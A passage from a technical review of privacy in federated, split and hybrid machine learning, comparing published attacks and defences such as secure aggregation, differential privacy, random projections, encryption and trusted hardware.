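| Hybrid with clipping and noise | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The attack scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence that split learning is safe. The attack would probably score the same even if the clients sent the server their raw records. Akter and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test records have similar ages, diagnoses and other values, and a classifier that sees only those values has little to distinguish them.

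The networks trained on eICU also predicted deaths in hospital at close to chance, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.54. Networks that learned so little about their patients may reveal little about who those patients were. Akter and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker, a different cut or a larger model could change the result.

Akter and colleagues attacked only activations, so their experiment cannot show whether federated averaging would have leaked more or less. The white-box attack by Nasr and colleagues, which uses gradients, would have been a natural test of federated averaging. Akter and colleagues also measured total traffic for both methods. On NHANES, federated averaging used 0.78 MB and split learning used 33.23 MB. The figures were much closer on eICU, at 2.04 MB and 3.61 MB respectively. These figures include what the server sends back, so they are only a rough guide to what the clients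 reveal.

#### Accuracy under noise

*Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) compares 20 training methods, including federated averaging and SplitFed, on 22 medical image datasets. Mao, Tian and colleagues also ran what they call a privacy evaluation of 11 of the methods on two of the datasets. They added random noise to the parameters that clients send and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

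| Method | Skin lesions: no noise / strongest noise | Abdominal scans: no noise / strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77.6% / 66.8% | 82.0% / 63.2% |
| SplitFed | 78.5% / 79.0% | 83.8% / 83.0% |

SplitFed lost almost no accuracy, and Mao and colleagues suggest that splitting the model confines the noise to the clients. The small loss is a practical advantage if clients have to add noise, but the test included no attacker, so it cannot show how much the noise protected the data under either method.

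The comparison also applies noise unevenly. A federated client sends every parameter in the network, so the noise affects the whole model. A SplitFed client sends activations and the parameters of its own layers, and the formula that Mao and colleagues give adds noise only to the parameters. The server could therefore receive accurate activations however much noise the clients add to their weights. A method can keep its accuracy in this test because no noise is added to the most revealing part of what its clients send.

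#### Comparisons of split-learning variants

Gawali and colleagues trained models with federated learning, split learning and SplitFed on the same chest X-rays, with the same five clients and the same two network designs. They compared the methods on classification performance, training time, communication and computation but not on leakage, though the setup would suit that comparison too.

*Federated or Split?*, a 2021 paper by Turina, Zhang and colleagues, is about two variants of split learning, despite its title. Both variants let clients train in parallel. In one, all the clients share a server. In the other, each client has its own server, and another server averages the weights of the server-side layers. Clients in both variants send activations and keep their own weights, so neither variant shows what an ordinary federated client would reveal.

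A follow-up paper, *Privacy and Efficiency of Communications in Federated Split Learning* (Zhang, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), describes the attack in more detail. The attacker intercepts a client's activations, knows the architecture of the client's layers and has similar data. It trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the activations. The paper defines attack resilience as the share of reconstructed images that a separate classifier misclassifies. If the classifier gets 300 of 1,000 images right, the resilience is 0.7.

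This measure is easy to understand, but it captures only whether a classifier can still recognize an image's class. A reconstructed face could be clear enough to identify someone and still count as a failure if the classifier mislabeled it. In standard split learning, the server already has the label, so it learns nothing new from recognizing the class. The attack also needs activations, which a federated client never sends. A comparison on this measure would require running a gradient attack on the federated client and using the same classifier to score both sets of reconstructions.

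Pasquini and colleagues conclude that split learning appears worse than federated learning because it "consistently leaks more information" and makes attacks harder to detect. The claim about detection is well founded, because only federated clients can inspect the whole network.

Their experiments attack only split learning, so they do not establish the claim about information. The claim is plausible for large clients and early cuts, where the server receives detailed activations for each image and could compute most of the federated gradient itself. But "consistently" is too strong for small clients. *SPEAR* recovered batches of 20 images exactly from the gradients of a fully connected network, while *UnSplit* and SDAR recovered only approximate images from activations.

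## Which added protections suit which method?

In their 2018 survey, Vepakomma and colleagues listed the protections that researchers had already combined with each method. They listed differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation for federated learning, but nothing for large-batch synchronous SGD or split learning. Such protections are fairly easy to add to synchronous SGD, because its server averages gradients much as a federated server averages updates. Split learning is harder to protect because the server has to calculate with each example's activations.

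### Secure aggregation

A federated server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to change the model. Secure aggregation provides that sum without revealing the individual updates. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 12, −2 and 5 for one weight. Each pair of clients first agrees on a random number, called a mask, that is kept secret from the server. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

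| Client | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +40 | +7 | | 59 |
| B | −2 | −40 | | +23 | −19 |
| C | 5 | | −7 | −23 | −25 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Real protocols draw the masks from a very large range and let the sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so a single message reveals nothing about the update in it. For the weighted average in FedAvg, each client can multiply its update by its number of examples and mask both the product and the count, so that the server learns only the two totals.

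The masks no longer cancel if a client drops out. Without B's message, the server has 59 − 25 = 34, although the updates of A and C add up to 17. A and C can correct this by revealing the masks they shared with B, since 34 − 40 + 23 = 17. But if B's message was only late, the server can then use those masks to recover B's update: −19 + 40 − 23 = −2. Protocols designed for phones therefore give each client its own second mask, which the other clients help to remove only if that client's message arrived in time. Synchronous SGD would need this precaution at every step, because it deliberately drops the slowest workers' gradients.

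The same trick does not work for activations. Suppose a unit on the split-learning server subtracts 2 from its input and applies ReLU. The activations 1 and 5 produce 0 and 3, which add up to 3, but their sum, 6, produces 4.

Zaland and colleagues nevertheless propose averaging activations over groups of at least three clients. With ResNet-18, averaging alone reduced the structural similarity between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions from 0.949 to 0.752. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it made no real difference (0.846 and 0.852). When they also added noise to the images, the model's accuracy fell by only about 2 to 2.5%.

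This small loss is hard to reconcile with averaging the activations. All clients in a group would receive the same result from the server, and they begin each round with identical last layers, so they would predict the same label even for different objects. The algorithm printed in the paper may explain the discrepancy, because it runs each client's own activations through the group's shared server layers without averaging them.

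#### What secure aggregation leaves exposed

The sum can still reveal data. If three workers each compute a gradient over 20 images, the average is the gradient over all 60. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, *SPEAR++* recovered every batch of 65 images, so an attack like it could probably recover these 60. Secure aggregation would then hide only which worker each image came from. It offers much more protection when thousands of phones contribute to the sum.

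Secure aggregation also leaves the model exposed. Other clients still see the combined weights and can use them for membership inference, as in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. A curious server can do much the same.

A malicious server can also isolate one client's update. If its operator secretly runs clients A and C, it can subtract their updates from the total of 15 to get B's. Or it can send B the real model and everyone else a version with biases so negative that the first layer's ReLU units always output zero. The other clients' gradients for that layer are then zero, so the layer's summed gradient is B's alone. To prevent these attacks, clients must check that they all received the same weights and that the other participants are genuine.

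### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on one person. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding a patient's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The factor is 55 for ε = 4 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so a large ε guarantees very little. The δ term adds a small probability to this limit and should be far below one divided by the number of records. A "record" can mean one example or a client's entire dataset. Protecting the entire dataset is a stronger guarantee and usually requires more noise.

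#### Noise on gradients

The standard procedure, which Vepakomma and colleagues reproduce in their survey, first clips each example's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit C. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the sum, and divides by the number of examples.

The two gradients used earlier, (12, 2) and (−1.5, −0.25), have lengths of about 12.2 and 1.5. Clipping with C = 5 shrinks the first to (4.93, 0.82) and leaves the second unchanged. Their average falls from (5.25, 0.875) to (1.72, 0.29), so clipping alone distorts the step. With σ = 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 2.5, which is larger than the averaged gradient. With 1,000 examples instead of two, the standard deviation would be 0.005.

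The error in the average also depends on who adds the noise. Suppose 10,000 clients contribute, and one client's update is safe if the message containing it has noise of standard deviation s. If the server adds this noise once to the sum, the error in the average has standard deviation s/10,000. If the clients don't trust the server and each adds the full noise to its own update, the errors only partly cancel, and the standard deviation is s/100, which is 100 times as large.

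Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise without requiring the clients to trust the server. Each client adds noise with a standard deviation of only s/100, which would be too little to protect its update by itself. But the server sees only the sum, in which the noise from all 10,000 clients has a standard deviation of s. If some clients collude with the server, they can subtract their own noise, so the honest clients have to add a little extra.

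Adding the full noise to every update can severely reduce accuracy. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 clients and ε = 4 in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 29.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.8% to 35.1% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The noise did stop the attack they tried, which was gradient matching on single images. The PSNR of the reconstructions fell from 16.2 to 7.9 decibels on CIFAR-10 and from 32.6 to 7.7 on EMNIST.

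They did not test adding noise to the sum. By the calculation above, this would have reduced the error in the average by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. With so few clients, accuracy might still have dropped substantially. A group of 20 hospitals therefore benefits much less from aggregation than a phone network does.

Ren and Zhang explain why longer training does not make up for the noise. As the weights approach the optimum, the gradient shrinks but the noise stays the same size, so the weights keep moving around the optimum. For a loss function with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, their upper bound on the remaining gap grows with the square of the noise scale and the square of the clipping limit.

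One defence adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. For the gradient (12, 2), it could add a multiple of (−2, 12). This changes the gradient, but a small enough step still lowers the loss. However, the direction of the noise depends on the data, so the method loses the (ε, δ) guarantee of differential privacy and has to rely on narrower arguments and experiments with known attacks.

#### Noise on activations

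In split learning, there is no sum over many clients to dilute the noise. Suppose a client scales each list of 4,096 activations to length 1, so a typical activation is about 1/64. Replacing one example with another can change the list by a distance of up to 2. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the usual formula for Gaussian noise is

σ = 2 · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 9.7

The noise on each activation is therefore about 620 times as large as the activation. If 10,000 federated clients sent updates of the same size and the server added this noise once to their sum, the noise in the average would be about 0.001. That is a sixteenth of a typical value if the updates mostly point the same way.

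In a 2026 experiment, Deng and colleagues found much milder drawbacks than this calculation suggests. They clipped the activations, added noise and ran the *UnSplit* attack on the noisy activations. The table shows the structural similarity of the reconstructed images to the originals.

| ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

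At ε = 2, the reconstructions looked like random speckles, and the model lost at most 3% accuracy. At ε = 10, accuracy sometimes rose by about 1%, perhaps because a little noise reduced overfitting.

The noise may have been weaker than these values of ε imply. Deng and colleagues' formula limits the sum of the absolute values of an example's activations to S. At ε = 2, the noise on each activation then has a scale of S. Judging by the transmission times they report, ResNet-18 sent around 60,000 activations per image, so their average absolute value could be at most S/60,000. A network could hardly learn from such a weak signal. The experiments may have used looser clipping than the formula describes, in which case the true ε would be higher.

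The design also prevents privacy loss from accumulating over repeated training passes. The data owner uses fixed, pre-trained layers, so it can compute the noisy activations once and reuse them throughout training. In ordinary split learning, the client updates its layers and sends new activations for each example in every pass. Simply adding the values of ε for 85 passes at ε = 2 each would give a total of 170. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the guarantee still weakens with every pass.

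*UnSplit* is also a fairly weak attack because it uses no auxiliary data. A different attack, which was more successful on text, grouped similar activations to work out which of the invented labels used by Deng and colleagues stood for the same true label. At ε = 2, it recovered none of the groups on CIFAR-10 but 83% on news articles with a small language model.

Other evidence is less favourable to adding noise to activations. Khan and Michalas cite a study by Abuadbba and colleagues in which such noise reduced leakage but greatly lowered accuracy. They also cite a study by Gawron and Stubbings in which a malicious server could still infer private data by hijacking the client's layers.

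### Changing what the activations contain

Formal guarantees for activations reduce accuracy so much that most defences for split learning instead try to remove information the task doesn't need. These defences reduce accuracy less, but the only evidence that they work is how well they resist particular attacks.

#### A penalty on distance correlation

NoPeek, a 2020 method by Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, trains the client's layers to produce activations that are less closely related to the inputs. The loss becomes

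task loss + α · distance correlation(inputs, activations)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The client can calculate the distance correlation on each batch by itself and add its gradient to the one the server returns.

Suppose three patients are 20, 40 and 60 years old, and their activations are 10, 20 and 30. The distances between activations are proportional to those between ages, so the distance correlation is 1. If the task is only to recognize patients over 50, the client could send 0, 0 and 1 instead, and the server could no longer work out anyone's exact age. The distance correlation calculated from these three patients would still be about 0.89, so it can stay high even when little information remains.

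A similar defence did not stop *UnSplit* from copying the client's layers. A malicious server can also steer the client towards an encoding that satisfies the penalty but remains easy to decode. *LightSplit* adds that attackers can adapt to such defences by learning which private features remain in the protected activations. The penalty may still help against simple attacks.

#### A deeper cut

Giving the client more layers removes detail even without added noise. Zaland and colleagues tested three cut points in ResNet-18, while also adding their noise to the images and averaging over groups. The table shows the structural similarity of the reconstructions to the original images.

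| Client's part ends after | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| First group of blocks | 0.762 | 0.882 |
| Second group of blocks | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Third group of blocks | 0.035 | 0.043 |

The sharp fall in reconstruction quality at the deepest cut may reflect a badly trained decoder rather than strong protection. The mean squared error on CIFAR-10 was 0.313. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, that is far above the 0.06 that guessing a plain picture would give. The decoder mirrored the client's layers, so it got deeper with each deeper cut, and deeper decoders are harder to train. SDAR's error rose much more gradually with depth, which is probably a better guide to what a capable attacker could do.

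#### Random projections

*LightSplit*, from May 2026, shortens the list of activations before the client sends it. If z is the original list of d numbers, the client sends only k numbers:

z̃ = Rᵀz

R is a fixed random matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The server knows R and can multiply by it to get a list with the original number of entries, but it cannot recover what the client discarded.

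With z = (3, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8), the client sends 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The server turns this into (1.56, 2.08). The activations (1, 2.5) would have produced the same message, so the server cannot tell the two apart. Because R stays fixed, the client's layers can learn to put useful information where the projection preserves it. When k is large enough, random projections also roughly preserve the distances between examples, which helps the server distinguish classes.

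An optional penalty makes the activations of examples with the same label more alike, so the server learns more about the typical member of a class and less about each individual. The next table shows how well SDAR reconstructed CIFAR-10 images in the U-shaped variant when the client sent an eighth as many numbers as usual. Learned compression, a rival method, trains a small layer to reduce how many numbers the client sends.

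| Protection | Mean squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.83 |
| Learned compression | 0.0185 | 0.68 |
| Random projection | 0.0163 | 0.52 |
| Random projection, penalty 0.01 | 0.0263 | 0.37 |
| Random projection, penalty 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.53 |

Random projection reduces the similarity more than learned compression, although its error is slightly lower. All these errors are well below the 0.06 of a plain picture, so SDAR still recovers a good deal. Strengthening the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 made SDAR's images more accurate by both measures, though a third measure, of how similar they look to people, improved slightly. With 32 times fewer numbers and no penalty, the similarity fell to about 0.35.

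FORA also produced worse images with the projection. *UnSplit*'s errors on handwritten digits rose by 27%, but they were identical at every compression level, penalty and random choice of R that the researchers tried, and the images were completely black. The attack had probably stopped working for a technical reason, so its failure is weak evidence about how much information remained.

The loss of accuracy was moderate. With eightfold compression and no penalty, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.5% to 52.8% on CIFAR-100. A small trained network on the server raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 56.5%. But when each client kept its own first layers, the stronger penalty roughly halved accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack tests used other networks, so the accuracy and protection figures come from different models.

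Random projection also saves traffic. Eightfold compression reduced the data exchanged at the cut from 152.6 GB to 19.1 GB with five clients and 100 passes over CIFAR-10. Unlike a deeper cut, it adds almost no work for the client. It therefore makes sense as a default defence against a curious server, but it gives no formal guarantee and does not protect labels. PrivPair, the defence for language models described earlier, also alters activations on the client and lacks a formal guarantee.

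### Encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. In federated learning and synchronous SGD, the server mainly has to add, which even the simpler schemes can do. It can return the encrypted sum to the clients without learning it, so it sees less than it would with secure aggregation. However, the clients need a key to decrypt the result, and if they all share the same one, a dishonest client can give it to the server and expose everyone's updates.

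Homomorphic encryption can add considerable traffic. With typical settings, CKKS, a common scheme for approximate arithmetic on encrypted numbers, turns 4,096 numbers into about 400 kB of data, roughly 25 times their normal size. The masks in secure aggregation make each message only slightly larger, which is a strong reason to prefer them when the server needs only a sum.

Encrypted split learning is much more demanding, because the server has to multiply by its weights and apply nonlinear functions. The encryption schemes cannot compute ReLU directly, so developers replace it with polynomials that approximate it. Khan and Michalas describe two systems that avoid most of this difficulty by leaving the server just one fully connected layer. In the first, the server could still infer information from the gradients in the backward pass. The second prevented this but kept the one-layer limit,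 so the client still has to compute every other layer and gains little from split learning.

In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result together, each holding a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. Khan and Michalas report that one such technique, function secret sharing, prevents leakage from activations and feature-space hijacking. It needs less communication than homomorphic encryption, but they consider it far from practical. Such schemes usually require two or more servers that do not collude.

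*LightSplit* reports that homomorphic encryption increases computation by several orders of magnitude, which is too much for clients with weak hardware. Fully encrypted split learning is therefore not currently realistic for a large image classifier or language model. It might suit a small model for hospital records if the hospitals can wait longer for the result.

Trusted hardware can run ReLU and any other layer with far less computation than homomorphic encryption because it works on unencrypted numbers. The server's processor runs the program in a protected area called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, a client gets the processor's signed proof of which program is running. The client then encrypts its message so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

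A hardware enclave suits split learning well, because it can process each example separately without showing the activations to the operator. Federated clients can also use it to verify that the server follows the agreed procedure. But clients have to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing, watching memory access or tampering with the hardware. An operator who owns the machine has more opportunity than most to try these attacks.

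None of these methods limits what the finished model reveals. Allaart and colleagues distinguish security, which prevents unauthorized access to the data and model, from privacy, which prevents the model from leaking information about its training data. Encryption provides the first and differential privacy the second. A hospital that encrypts every message may still need differential privacy if outsiders will use the model.

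### Hybrids of federated and split learning

SplitFed and similar hybrids need two kinds of protection, because a training server receives activations and a second server averages the clients' weights. Secure aggregation can protect the weights, since the second server needs only their sum. The activations need noise, a projection or an enclave. *LightSplit* states that it offers no protection against attacks on the model updates that clients share.

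Most hybrids also assume that the two servers do not collude, and they still need this assumption with secure aggregation. Secure aggregation hides each client's own weights, but all clients begin a round with the same averaged weights. If the second server passes these on, the training server knows exactly which function produced the first batch of activations in each round. It can then try to invert that function directly, without building a substitute for the client's layers.

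A hybrid's privacy can depend heavily on the second server, as it does in the system by Zaland and colleagues. At the end of each round, that server receives the first, middle and last parts of the network for averaging. It therefore sees as much as an ordinary federated server, including changes in the last layer that can reveal labels. According to the paper, it also averages the activations, so it would see every client's activations. The researchers treat only the training server as curious in their threat model, and their experiments do not test what the second server could learn.

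Formal guarantees also have to cover both messages, because the same patient's record affects the activations and the weights. If the noise on the activations gives ε = 2 and the noise on the weights gives ε = 4, simple addition gives a total of ε = 6 for anyone who sees both.

Two legally separate organisations could run the servers. For example, hospitals might run the averaging server themselves and leave only the training server to an outside company. That would reduce the risk of collusion between the servers' operators, but not the risk of collusion between the company and a dishonest hospital.
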